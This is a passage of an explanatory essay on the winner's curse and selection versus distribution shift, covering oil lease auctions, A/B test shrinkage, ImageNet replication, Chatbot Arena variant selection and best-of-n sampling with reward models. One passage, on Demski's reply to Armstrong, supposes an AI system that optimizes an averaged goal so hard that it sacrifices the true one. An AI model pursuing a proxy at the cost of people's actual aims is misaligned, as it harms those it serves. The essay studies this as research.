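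A change in rivals' bidding can invalidate a claim that a company has checked correctly. Suppose the three rivals begin bidding $10 million lower relative to their estimates, while the company bids as before. It will now win about half of its auctions instead of a quarter, often without having the highest estimate. Winning is therefore weaker evidence that it has overestimated the tract, and its expected error when it wins falls from $12 million to about $8.6 million. The rivals' new bids change the average value of the tracts the company wins with a given estimate, but they don't change the average value given all four estimates, because only the bids are different.

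Sometimes the estimates change as well. Capen told AAPG Explorer that when Atlantic first tried to correct its overbidding, the geologists lowered their estimated chances of success, the geophysicists shrank the targets, and Campbell took off another 30% or so. Atlantic then bid so low that it bought nothing. Kagel heard of the opposite response from a friend, a geologist at a major oil company. When the bidding department cut its bids relative to the estimates and the company stopped winning, the geologists raised their estimates because they wanted to drill. Once geologists change how they estimate, a $100 million estimate no longer corresponds to the same average value as when the company checked, even across every tract it bids on. The company can't correct for this by knowing the auction's selection rule, so it has to check its geologists again.

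## Launching the winners of online experiments

In an A/B test, a firm shows the new version of an app or web page to one random group of users and the old version to another, then compares the results to decide whether to make the change. A large firm may run thousands of these tests. If it launches the changes with the largest measured effects and adds those effects up, the optimizer's curse makes the total too high.

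Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, give figures for one such series. Slingshot AI used A/B tests to revise the standing instructions for Ash, its mental health chatbot. In each of eight rounds, it tested up to three new versions for about 48 hours and kept the one that most increased the share of users who came back the next day, provided that version passed safety checks. In one round, no version beat the current one. Compounding the measured gains of the seven winners gives an improvement of 29.4%, but first shrinking each gain towards the average for all the versions tested reduces this to 13.2%. Over the same period, next-day returns across the whole app rose by 13.7%. The app was changing in other ways and that figure has no control group, so Zhu and colleagues don't treat it as confirmation.

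The remedy is the shrinkage that Smith and Winkler recommended for projects. A firm with thousands of past tests can estimate the prior from its own records, which the executive with ten projects could hardly do. But statisticians disagree about whether a Bayesian who has the right prior must also correct for selection.

### One test each, or tests until one succeeds

The disagreement goes back to Dawid's selection paradox. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) quotes Dawid's argument that no correction is needed because Bayesian posterior distributions are "already fully conditioned on the data". The posterior is the distribution of V given the data, so a firm that knows a test's result learns nothing more about V from the fact that it picked the test because of that result. Many statisticians distrust this argument because they judge a method by how it would perform in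 repeated experiments with the true effect held fixed, and selection changes which results they would see.

Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, argues that the answer depends on how the effects and the data arise. For example, suppose half of a firm's ideas are worth nothing and half are worth $2 million a year. A test measures an idea's value with an error of −$2 million, zero or +$2 million, each equally likely, and the firm launches the idea if the measured value is at least $2 million.

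First, suppose the firm tests 600 different ideas once each. It launches 100 worthless ideas and 200 good ones. Their measured values add up to $800 million and their true values to $400 million. Before any selection, ideas measured at $2 million were worth $1 million on average, and ideas measured at $4 million were each worth $2 million. If the firm uses these averages as its forecasts, it correctly predicts $400 million for the launched ideas without any further correction.

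Now let the firm retest each idea until it gets a result of at least $2 million, and record only that result. Every idea passes eventually, so the firm launches all 600, and they are worth $600 million. The same forecasts now add up to $750 million. The table shows why:

| Recorded result | Launched after one test | Launched after repeated tests |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 100 worthless, 100 good | 300 worthless, 150 good |
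| $4 million | 0 worthless, 100 good | 0 worthless, 150 good |

After repeated testing, an idea with a recorded result of $2 million is worth only $0.67 million on average. The firm can calculate this directly by dividing, for each kind of idea, the probability of the recorded result by the probability that a single test passes. The ratio is 1 for a worthless idea (1/3 divided by 1/3) and 1/2 for a good one (1/3 divided by 2/3), so worthless ideas are twice as common as good ones among ideas with that result. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) describes this correction as combining the prior with the "selective likelihood", the probability of the data given that they passed.

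Yekutieli calls the effect random in the first case, where the firm draws a new effect with each result and then keeps or drops the pair, and fixed in the second, where the firm draws the effect once and redraws only the result. In Yekutieli's simulation of the first case, 888 of 932 selected effects (95.3%) lay inside their 95% intervals, although the intervals were not adjusted for selection.

Only the repeated tests involve a conditional shift, and the firm could avoid it by keeping its failed results, which are also evidence about an idea's value. A result of −$2 million, for instance, can only come from a worthless idea. If the firm conditions on every result it obtained for an idea, the ordinary posterior is correct, because those results determine when it stopped testing. Dawid's argument therefore still holds for repeated tests if "the data" includes the failures. Similarly, the correction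 in the auction depended on whether the bidder could see its rivals' estimates.

Yekutieli adds that a Bayesian with a non-informative prior, such as the flat one in the auction model, must also adjust for selection. With a flat prior, the firm wouldn't shrink its estimates, so it would expect the full measured gain from every winner. A firm whose ideas mostly do little has no reason to think its effects came from anything like a flat distribution, so the argument from the first case doesn't apply.

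### Learning the correction from the other tests

A firm can sometimes work out the right shrinkage without estimating the prior at all. Efron's paper *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) uses a formula that Robbins first reported in 1956. Suppose that an estimate U is normally distributed around the true effect V with standard deviation σ, and let f(u) be the density of estimates across all tests. Then

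E[V | U = u] = u + σ² f′(u)/f(u).

The formula follows from the fact that f(u) is the average, over all true effects v, of the normal density centered at v. The slope of that normal density at u is its value there times (v − u)/σ². Averaging the slope over v gives f′(u) = f(u) × (E[V | U = u] − u)/σ², and rearranging gives the formula.

The formula doesn't contain the prior, so the firm needs only its noise level and a smoothed histogram of its estimates. Suppose σ is 1 and the density of estimates near 3 is falling at a rate that would halve it over the next unit. Then f′/f is −0.69, and changes with an estimate of 3 have a true effect of about 2.3 on average. The correction is large where the histogram falls steeply because many more tests could have reached 3 through good luck from a smaller true effect than through bad luck from a larger one. If the true effects are normally distributed,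 the formula reduces to ordinary shrinkage.

Launching every change above a fixed cut-off doesn't affect the correction, because it multiplies the density above the cut-off by a constant, which cancels in f′/f. In principle, a firm that had kept only the results of launched changes could still calculate the correction. In practice, the slope is hardest to estimate among the few largest results, where the firm most wants it. The firm must also decide which tests belong in one histogram, a question Efron discusses as "relevance".

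Methods that learn the prior, or the correction itself, from the data are called empirical Bayes.

### Meta's hybrid shrinkage

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, by Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), and a longer paper of the same title by Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) present Meta's version of empirical Bayes. Both papers prove that a firm needs no correction for selection when it tests different ideas once each, a case they call joint selection. The proof resembles the earlier one for independent projects. Selection divides both the joint density of estimates and effects and the density of estimates alone by the same probability of a launch. That probability cancels, so the distribution of V given U doesn't change. The papers also give an example that does need correcting, in which a firm tests a single change to a recommender system several times and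 estimates its effect from only the successful tests.

The theorem assumes that the prior is right, and the rest of their work is about what to do when it may not be. The usual approach, which they call global shrinkage, gives every test the same normal prior with variance τ, estimated from past experiments. This shrinks every estimate by the same proportion if the tests are equally noisy. If most changes do almost nothing and a few do a great deal, it takes far too much off the few. Hybrid shrinkage therefore gives each test its own prior variance, which increases with the size of the estimate. With a prior mean of zero and their default settings, the variance is (u² + τ)/4. The forecast is then u times this variance, divided by the variance plus σ². The table compares the two methods for τ = σ = 1:

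| Estimate | Forecast, global shrinkage | Forecast, hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.24 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

Global shrinkage halves every estimate, while hybrid shrinkage never subtracts more than about 0.9, and subtracts less and less as estimates become very large. Hybrid shrinkage therefore assumes that big effects are rare but do occur. If the true effects are instead normal with variance 1, changes with an estimate of 4 are worth 2 on average, and the hybrid forecast of 3.24 is much too high. Hybrid shrinkage also uses each estimate twice, to set the width of the prior and as evidence, so the theorem, which takes the prior as given, doesn't strictly apply. Mudd and colleagues accept this shortcut because it gives them a formula simple enough to run on thousands of experiments.

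Their simulations show the same trade-off. In 10,000 simulated experiments with the right prior, the errors of global shrinkage were centered on zero at every launch threshold, while the raw estimates of launched changes were too high. No other method can be expected to beat global shrinkage in this setting. They then made the prior wrong in two ways. When they centered it on zero but gave the true effects a higher average, global shrinkage got worse as the gap widened, and the hybrid eventually did better. When they drew the true effects from a heavy-tailed distribution, global shrinkage did worse in the extreme case than no correction. The hybrid beat the raw estimates throughout.

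A third simulation did not alter the prior but left part of the selection out of the analysis. The simulated firm launched a change only if it did well on two measures, such as clicks and revenue, but the analysis used only revenue. If the two effects are correlated, success on clicks is further evidence of a good effect on revenue. Launched changes then have larger true effects on revenue, on average, than other changes with the same revenue estimate, so global shrinkage lowers their estimates too much. The hybrid had less bias here but a larger mean squared error.

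To test the methods on real data, they took 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new samples and compared each forecast with the second result. The mean absolute error, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the raw estimates, 1.121 for global shrinkage and 1.012 for the hybrid, which is about 21% lower than for the raw estimates. The second results are noisy too, so even perfect forecasts would have shown some error, and the improvement relative to the true effects may well be larger. They also report that global shrinkage shrank the winners' estimates too much, which suggests that Meta's effects do have heavy tails.

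These results are less informative about the winner's curse, because a mean absolute error doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or just imprecise. In the 2025 paper, Mudd and colleagues also checked intervals meant to be right 90% of the time. The intervals were right 92% of the time for the raw estimates and 91% for both kinds of shrinkage, so any selection among these 167 experiments hadn't made the uncorrected intervals unreliable.

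### When another method does better

How well a correction works also depends on what the firm wants to know. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate three quantities. The selective winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus the winner's true value. The global winner's curse is the same estimate minus the true value of the best option. Regret is what the firm loses by not picking the best option, and it equals the selective curse minus the global curse. In Smith and Winkler's example with three alternatives whose true values are 1 apart, these quantities average 0.54, 0.22 and 0.32.

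When the options are equally noisy, the firm minimizes regret by simply picking the highest estimate. Holding back data for a second estimate makes the choice worse, as it did for the executive. For example, a firm might split 100 users between two versions whose true values differ by 0.2 standard deviations of individual outcomes. The formula in Berman and colleagues implies that the firm would pick the worse version 16% of the time if it chose using all the data and 24% of the time if it chose using half.

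In their simulations, the best way to forecast the winner's value depended on the gap between the versions. The raw estimate was good enough when the gap was at least 0.8 standard deviations, but cross-fitting had the least bias when the gap was smaller or zero. Cross-fitting picks a winner on each half of the data, estimates its value on the other half, and averages the two estimates. If the two winners are different versions, the average describes neither. Correcting the bias can also make the estimate noisier, which matters if the firm mainly wants to know whether a challenger beats a well-tuned current version.

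Empirical Bayes removed less of the bias here than one might expect from Meta's results, largely because Berman and colleagues estimate the prior from the versions within a single experiment. With two versions, there is only one difference to estimate it from. If each estimate has a standard error of 1 and they differ by 1, the estimated variance of the true values is zero, and the forecast for both versions is the average of the two estimates. Berman and colleagues also simulated experiments modeled on the testing platform Optimizely, with 5,700 visitors, two to ten versions, and no effect in 82% of the versions. Cross-fitting had the least bias when there were few versions, and empirical Bayes did comparatively better as the number grew. Empirical Bayes had the lowest mean squared error with few versions, but with more versions, bootstrap corrections, which estimate the bias by resampling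 the data, had lower error.

A firm with no usable history can also report an interval that needs no prior. The standard approach makes every option's interval wide enough that all of them probably contain their true values at once, including the winner's. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, narrow the winner's interval with a "zoom correction" that mostly ignores options too far behind to have had a real chance of winning. If ten options are nearly tied and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the simplest version's 90% interval extends about 2.6 either side of the winner's estimate, compared with 1.6 without a correction. If one option is far ahead, the interval shrinks back towards 1.6. An older method, which conditions on which option won, can give extremely wide intervals when several options are close. A firm that wants to budget for its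 launched changes still needs a best guess of their effects, which the zoom interval doesn't provide.

The firm can also test each launched change again and report the new result, much as the executive could forecast with a second estimate. This works even if the firm retested each idea until it passed, but it requires another experiment for every launch.

### Whether the prior is right

The proof that a Bayesian's forecasts are right on average uses her own prior. Demski objects in *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?* that the proof establishes nothing about the real frequencies unless the prior matches them. If it doesn't, the Bayesian might see hundreds of her forecasts come out too high, update on every one, and still forecast too high.

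The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that at least one of the hypotheses under consideration is true, which Demski calls realizability. This assumption can fail in global shrinkage. A firm that assumes normally distributed effects can learn the best value of τ from its data, but if the real distribution has heavy tails, no value of τ is right, and more tests will only make the firm more confident in the one that fits best.

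Demski prefers a learner that tracks how its forecasts turn out and corrects them. If options with an expected value above 0.99 usually turn out to be worth 0.5, it marks all such options down, without needing to know the cause. The top options will then be ones it had rated at about 0.989. A commenter asked why overestimation matters if the highest-scoring option is still the best one. Demski replied that a single increasing correction, applied just before the choice, does not change which option is chosen, but errors can also affect earlier decisions, such as whether to spend resources to keep a category of options available. A firm would face the same problem if it gave more engineers to the team with the largest measured gains, when those gains were largest only because the team's tests were the noisiest.

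Demski was responding to the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed handling Goodhart's law by having an AI system represent its uncertainty about what people want and maximize expected value over the possibilities. Demski doubted that averaging many slightly wrong goals would produce a goal that was safe to optimize hard. If the true goal had less than half the weight, the system might sacrifice it completely to satisfy enough of the others.

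In the comments, Armstrong agreed that realizability is needed but said he could get it by construction. In his research a specified process defines the preferences, so a large enough set of possibilities will include the correct ones. The system also doesn't have to foresee every future problem, as long as it would recognize one when it arose. He also argued that the true goal risks losing everything only if its value is roughly proportional to the resources devoted to it. If losing some key ingredient would be very bad by that goal's standards, maximizing the average will usually preserve that ingredient. Demski still expected methods that don't assume realizability to be more robust, partly because people don't have exact utility functions.

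Armstrong's first point doesn't help a firm that runs A/B tests, whatever its merits for human preferences. The firm can only estimate the distribution of its true effects, not define it. But it can repeat its experiments and compare the results with its forecasts, which is much harder to do with human values. Mudd and colleagues call checking the prior's calibration vital, and their 167 repeated experiments are the kind of check Demski wants. The experiments showed that global shrinkage had made the winners' forecasts too low, the opposite of the error Demski feared.

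Such checks are weakest for the largest effects because those are rare. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, points out that a normal prior involves strong assumptions even when it looks vague. A drug researcher would need to know the true effects of dozens of drugs, and perhaps hundreds or thousands, to establish the prior's shape from data.

### A wrong prior and a changed population

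Suppose the true effects of a firm's changes and the errors in its tests both have a standard deviation of 1, but the firm believes the effects have a standard deviation of 2. It should halve its estimates, but it multiplies them by 0.8. It therefore forecasts an effect of 1.6 for a change with an estimate of 2, when the true effect of such changes is 1 on average. This gap exists across all the changes with that estimate before the firm launches any of them. Selection hasn't altered the relation between U and V, so the mistake is a modelling error.

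It can still look like a distribution shift. The forecast is too high by 0.3 times the estimate, so if the estimates average zero, the error does too. A firm that checked only the average error over all its tests would find nothing wrong, but would then be disappointed by nearly every batch of winners. The hiring firm's test had passed the same inadequate check.

A real shift could cause the same disappointment. Suppose the firm estimated its prior correctly, but its product has since matured and the standard deviation of true effects has fallen from 1 to 0.5. Changes with an estimate of 2 are now worth 0.4 on average instead of 1. Selection didn't cause this conditional shift, which the firm would also find in a random sample of its new tests. In the simulation with clicks and revenue, by contrast, selection did cause a conditional shift, because the firm launched changes using information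 it hadn't used in its forecasts.

Whether a wrong prior counts as a distribution shift depends on what the firm checked. The theorem holds for effects drawn from the prior, and the firm applies it to effects drawn from a different distribution. This can fairly be called a shift if the firm tested its method only on effects simulated from its own prior, because it then checked the method on one distribution and used it on another. But if the firm never checked the prior against anything, the prior was a wrong assumption from the start, and there is no earlier distribution for the real one to have shifted from.

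## Rebuilding the ImageNet test set: measuring selection and shift separately

A firm whose launched changes disappoint can't tell from that alone whether it picked lucky results or its product changed. Researchers in image recognition faced a similar doubt about ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which they had compared their models for almost a decade. A model's accuracy on ImageNet's fixed test set is a proxy for its accuracy on all the images the same procedure could have collected. Researchers had kept the models and settings that scored well on those particular images, so the best scores might be partly due to luck.

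In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new test images, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The model that did best on the old images fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

### Overfitting or different images

They split the drop into three parts. Let S be the old test set and D the distribution it came from, let S′ and D′ be the same for the new test set, and let A be a model's accuracy. Then

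A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)].

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which the old score overstates a model's accuracy because researchers tuned and chose models on the old test images. The second is the distribution gap, which is zero if the old and new procedures produce equally difficult images. The third is the sampling error from drawing the new images. It is small because the new images played no part in choosing the models, and with 10,000 of them the 95% interval is at most about one percentage point either side.

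Nobody can observe A(D), so the first two brackets can't be separated for a single model. A one-off choice among models could not have produced a drop this large. The old scores have a standard error of about 0.17 points near the top, so even the best of a thousand equally good models with independent errors would score only about half a point too high. Years of tuning could inflate the scores more, because each new model builds on choices that already did well on the same images.

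Recht and colleagues therefore compared many models. If later models owed their higher scores partly to tuning on the old images, an extra point on the old set should go with less than one extra point on the new set, just as an extra unit of estimate went with only half a unit of value in the ten-project example. Instead, an extra point on the old set went with 1.11 extra points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, a second benchmark that they rebuilt, the figure was 1.69. The ranking of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, an early and much weaker model, lost 12.5 points on ImageNet, while the best model lost 10.7. They concluded that the distribution gap was the main cause of the drop in scores.

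The slope is weaker evidence than it looks because harder images alone can raise it. Recht and colleagues explain the straight line with a simple model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill. In this model, making all the images harder by the same amount could turn accuracies of 83% and 56% into about 73% and 42%. The gap between the two classifiers would grow from 27 points to 31 even though neither had overfitted. That increase could mask some overfitting. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that overfitting would not affect the slope if it lowered every model's accuracy by the same number of points.

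Competitions on the data science platform Kaggle come closer to a clean test, because they score entries on a private holdout as well as a public leaderboard. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that public scores predicted the private ranking very well, even with thousands of teams. Every public score could still be somewhat too high without changing the ranking.

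The more direct evidence for a distribution gap came from the images. Following the original procedure, Recht and colleagues showed candidate photographs from the website Flickr to paid online workers and recorded each image's selection frequency, the fraction of workers who agreed that it showed the object named in its label. They then built three test sets from the same candidates:

| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy |
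|---|---|---|
| To match the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any image at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The highest available | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Small differences in how people filter photographs can evidently change accuracy by 14 points. But in the same measurements, the old images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly lower than the matched set's 0.73. If selection frequency measures how easy an image is, the matched set should have been about as easy as the old set.

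### How matching made the new images harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the discrepancy to noise in the matching. Here the options are images instead of models. V is the fraction of all possible workers who would accept an image's label, and U is the fraction who accepted it among the ten or so who saw the image.

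The people who built ImageNet had already discarded images that workers tended to reject, while the new Flickr candidates included many such images. As with the project estimates, each reading should move towards the average of its own population, which is lower for Flickr. Matching the images on U therefore leaves the new ones with a lower V.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads each time, their results match those of the rigged coins. But if you flip the kept fair coins ten more times, they will average five heads. No analysis of the first ten flips could have revealed this difference, because you used those flips to choose the coins.

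They also work out a simple case in which V has a Beta(α, β) distribution among the Flickr candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet. If n workers see each image, matching on U produces a set whose V has the distribution

n/(n + α + β) × (ImageNet) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × (Flickr candidates).

The first weight corresponds to k in the shrinkage formula. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, it is 71%, so the other 29% of the new set is unfiltered Flickr. The new set's average V is therefore 0.57 instead of the intended 0.60, although the measured averages agree. Forty workers would raise the weight to 91%, but no finite number of workers would raise it to 100%.

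Engstrom and colleagues tested whether this had happened by showing both sets of images to 40 new workers per image. The old images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set went from leading by two points to trailing by about 4.5. Both averages rose, probably because they screened their workers more carefully. The reversal makes sense because Recht and colleagues measured the old images after someone else had chosen them, so errors in those readings averaged out. But they chose the new images using the same readings they reported, which favored images whose readings were too high.

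The change of workers might have caused the reversal instead, so Engstrom and colleagues went back to the original responses. They repeated the matching with five workers' responses per image and held out the rest. The chosen images scored 2 to 3 points lower on the held-out responses than on the five used to choose them. Using five workers instead of ten also increased the accuracy drop from 12% to 14%, as one would expect if noise made the new set harder.

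They then asked how accurate the models would be on the new images if these had the same distribution of V as the old ones. The answer depends on how well one can recover V from noisy readings:

| Correction | Remaining drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 points |
| Reweight the new images by the 40-worker readings | 5.7 points |
| Also estimate the leftover bias from how the result changes with fewer workers | 4.6 points |
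| Model the distribution of V and the noise explicitly | 3.6 points (± 1.5) |

The simple reweighting still matches on a noisy measure, so it corrects too little. Under the explicit model, the failed match accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The exact figure depends on the choice of curves, but the other methods give results in the same direction with fewer assumptions.

Selection and shift are therefore compatible explanations for those 8.1 points. Fresh workers confirmed that the new images are harder, so the two test sets have different distributions. Selecting on a noisy measure caused that difference. Choosing among the Flickr candidates by U did not change their distribution of V given U. The mistake was to assume that this conditional distribution was the same in Flickr as in ImageNet.

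The correction also weakened the original case against overfitting. After the correction, each extra point on the old set corresponded to 1.01 points on the new one, with an uncertainty of 0.09, so later models no longer have a clear advantage. The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting, a real difference in the images, or noise that the correction doesn't model, such as workers who accept nearly everything. Two generations of workers, whose standards may have differed, had also accepted the old images, while only one had accepted the new ones.

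### Splitting up failed replications

Scientists argue about the same two explanations when an experiment fails to replicate. Journals prefer striking results, so the first estimate may have been lucky, but the second team may also have studied different people. Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, divide the difference between the two estimates into four parts:

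- sampling variability, which includes the bias from publishing only significant results;
- covariate shift, meaning differences in the participants' measured characteristics;
- mediation shift, meaning differences in how the treatment affected some measured intermediate step, such as mood;
- a residual for everything else.

To estimate covariate shift, they reweight the replication's participants so that the group resembles the original one in traits such as age and sex, then measure how much closer the two estimates become. Reweighting further to match the intermediate step gives the mediation shift. This method requires the replication to include every kind of person in the original study, because reweighting can't add people who are missing. For publication bias, they assume that journals treat all p-values below 0.05 alike, so that a result just under the threshold has the same chance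 of appearing in print as a far stronger one. This doesn't account for researchers who try several analyses until one gives a significant result.

They applied the method to three pairs of studies. In the first, Dutch students who moved their eyes from side to side while recalling a filmed car crash answered 1.14 fewer of 15 questions correctly than a control group. In a Californian replication, the difference was 0.09. The replicators suspected that their students' higher depression scores were responsible, but matching the two groups on depression and other traits made little difference. Publication bias explained almost nothing either, because the original p-value was far below the threshold. This left much of the gap between the two results unexplained. Another replication in the Netherlands also found little or no effect, which is evidence against a cultural explanation.

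The second pair gave a different result. American students who watched a comedy clip valued delayed payments about $3 more than those who watched a nature film (p = 0.027), while British students valued them 6 cents less. The replicators thought the clip had failed to cheer people up, perhaps because its comedian had since died. Matching on reported mood did not close the gap, but publication bias and chance together could explain all of it. The American estimate was about 2.2 standard errors from zero, and even if the clip had no effect, estimates that reached significance would average about 2.3.

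In the third pair, on a prompt meant to reduce the sharing of false news about COVID-19, the estimates were so noisy that chance could explain the whole difference.

Three pairs are too few to show how often each cause operates, but they do show that reweighting can rule out a proposed shift without ruling out shift in general, because the residual includes every unmeasured difference. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) suggests that measured shift is still useful for prediction. In two large replication projects, covariate shift explained little of the discrepancy directly, but its size helped predict the size of the unseen conditional shift. Prediction intervals that used this relationship remained reliable, while intervals that adjusted only for the measured differences missed too often.

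### Publishing the best of several private variants

Chatbot Arena is a case where the test stays the same and only the selection varies. Visitors submit a prompt and vote for the better of two answers from anonymous language models, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested several private variants there before publishing one. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

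Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names to measure the effect of luck. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. A company that published only the higher score would have gained 17 points over the lower one without changing the model. LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two confidence intervals overlap. They do, and with errors of that size, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But this supports the argument about selection, which requires only that scores are noisy and that a company can choose to publish the higher one.

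The size of the effect is more doubtful. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replied that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary choice of spread, and put the gain at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. That lower figure assumes identical submissions, so it measures only luck, whereas real variants also differ in quality. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1059 and 1097. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, in which case a company that publishes the higher-scoring version is also releasing a better model.

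Fresh votes can separate the two, just as repeating the test does for a launched change. LMArena said that if a model's maker had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. If the published score pools old and new votes, adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones would only halve the overstatement. Scoring the model on the new votes alone would remove it immediately.

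Collecting fresh votes would not reveal that a model had specialised in the Arena's prompts. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. A model that had specialised in this way would really be better at the Arena, but it would disappoint people who used it for something else, because of a shift between the test and its use.

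### Observations that separate selection from shift

In a new case, someone who sees a selected option fall short can make four checks, which give different results under the two explanations:

| Check | If the cause is selection on noise | If the cause is a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Score the winners again on fresh cases from the old source | Their scores fall | Their scores hold up |
| Score a random sample of options on the new cases | The average stays the same | The average falls too |
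| Repeat the selection with a less noisy score | The shortfall shrinks | The shortfall remains |
| Reweight the new cases to resemble the old ones | The shortfall remains | It shrinks, if the relevant differences were measured |

The first check is the most informative. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) ran it on language model leaderboards. They randomly split each benchmark's tasks in two, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. The leader's score was off by 2.38 points on average. A distribution shift can't explain this error, because a random split gives both halves the same distribution. The error would be smaller if all the tasks were used. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they estimate that the scores of the two tied leaders were 0.9 points too high. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven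 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

A fresh test set must be large enough to give a clear answer. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes such a check on a leaderboard for search systems. The system that ranked first on the public queries ranked third or fourth on average on the private ones. But there were only 45 private queries, against 5,793 public ones, so a drop of two or three places could easily be noise.

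The checks can also give a mixed result, because selection at one stage can cause a shift at the next. Someone who ran the second check on the rebuilt ImageNet would have seen even unremarkable models do worse, and correctly concluded that the images had changed. To find out why, they would have had to apply the first check to the images by asking new workers about them. Applying it to the models would have required unused images from the original collection, and Recht and colleagues knew of no such images. The builders of a new benchmark could create a reserve by collecting twice as many cases as they need and keeping a random half hidden for several years.

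## Picking the best of n answers from a language model

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt, a second model called a reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. This resembles the firm's hiring contest. The reward model has usually learned from people's choices between pairs of answers, and its score predicts which answers people would prefer. Here V is how good an answer really is, U is its score, and the base distribution is the distribution of answers the language model might write to the prompt.

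Recht and colleagues could only estimate how far their new images differed from the old ones. With best-of-n, the engineers know the selection rule exactly, so they can calculate how far it moves the distribution. They can also calculate how much they can learn about the selected answers by checking ordinary ones.

### How far selection moves the distribution

Let F(u) be the share of the model's answers that score below u, and suppose for now that no two answers have the same score. As with the hiring firm's applicants, the density ratio for an answer with score u is

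n × F(u)ⁿ⁻¹,

which never exceeds n. For n = 100, answers at the 99th percentile are 37 times as common among winners as among ordinary answers, while answers at the 90th percentile are about 340 times rarer. Only the top 4.5% become more common at all.

Because selection looks at nothing except the score, this is a covariate shift, as it was for the hiring firm.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence summarizes the size of the shift as a single number, the average logarithm of the density ratio among the winners. To calculate it, write t for F(u), an answer's percentile as a fraction. Among ordinary answers t is uniform between 0 and 1, and among winners it has density n tⁿ⁻¹. The average of log t under that density is −1/n, so the divergence is

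log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The best of 100 answers is about 3.6 nats from an ordinary answer, and the best of 60,000 is about 10.

This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), though researchers had used it for years as if it were always exact. If a model has two possible answers, each with probability one half, picking the better one can at most double its probability, so the divergence stays below log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly right when the model rarely writes the same answer twice. For n = 100, the paper's bound limits the error to 0.01 nats if no answer has a probability above about one in two million. Long answers usually meet that condition, unlike one-word answers.

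Ties also limit the shift when the reward model can only pass or fail an answer, a case that *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses. Suppose 20% of answers are correct, and the reward model passes 70% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It then passes 22% of all answers, of which 64% are correct. When n is large, at least one answer nearly always passes, and the system returns one of the passing answers at random. Accuracy therefore levels off at 64%, and no answer becomes more than about 4.5 times as common as it was before selection. If the reward model never passed a wrong answer, failing some correct ones would slow the improvement but would not limit the final accuracy.

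### What a thousand checked answers are worth

Suppose a team asks people to rate 1,000 ordinary answers and wants to know how good the best of 100 will be. It can reuse the ratings by weighting each one by its density ratio. The resulting estimate is correct on average, but nearly all of the weight falls on the few answers with the highest proxy scores.

Statisticians measure the loss by an effective sample size, which is the number of ratings divided by the mean squared density ratio. For best-of-n, the mean squared ratio is the average of n² t²ⁿ⁻² over a uniform t, or

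n²/(2n − 1).

For n = 100 this is about 50, so the team's 1,000 ratings are worth about 20 ratings of actual winners.

The winner may also score higher than anything the team has checked. Put the n new answers together with m checked ones. All of them come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the highest score, and the probability that one of the new answers has it is n/(n + m). (With m = 1, this is the chance that the winner outscores a single fresh answer, n/(n + 1), which Beirami and colleagues prove is the most that best-of-n can achieve.) The table shows both effects for 1,000 checked answers:

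| n | KL divergence, nats | Ratings of winners that 1,000 ordinary ratings are worth | Chance that the winner outscores all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 190 | 1% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 20 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2 | 50% |
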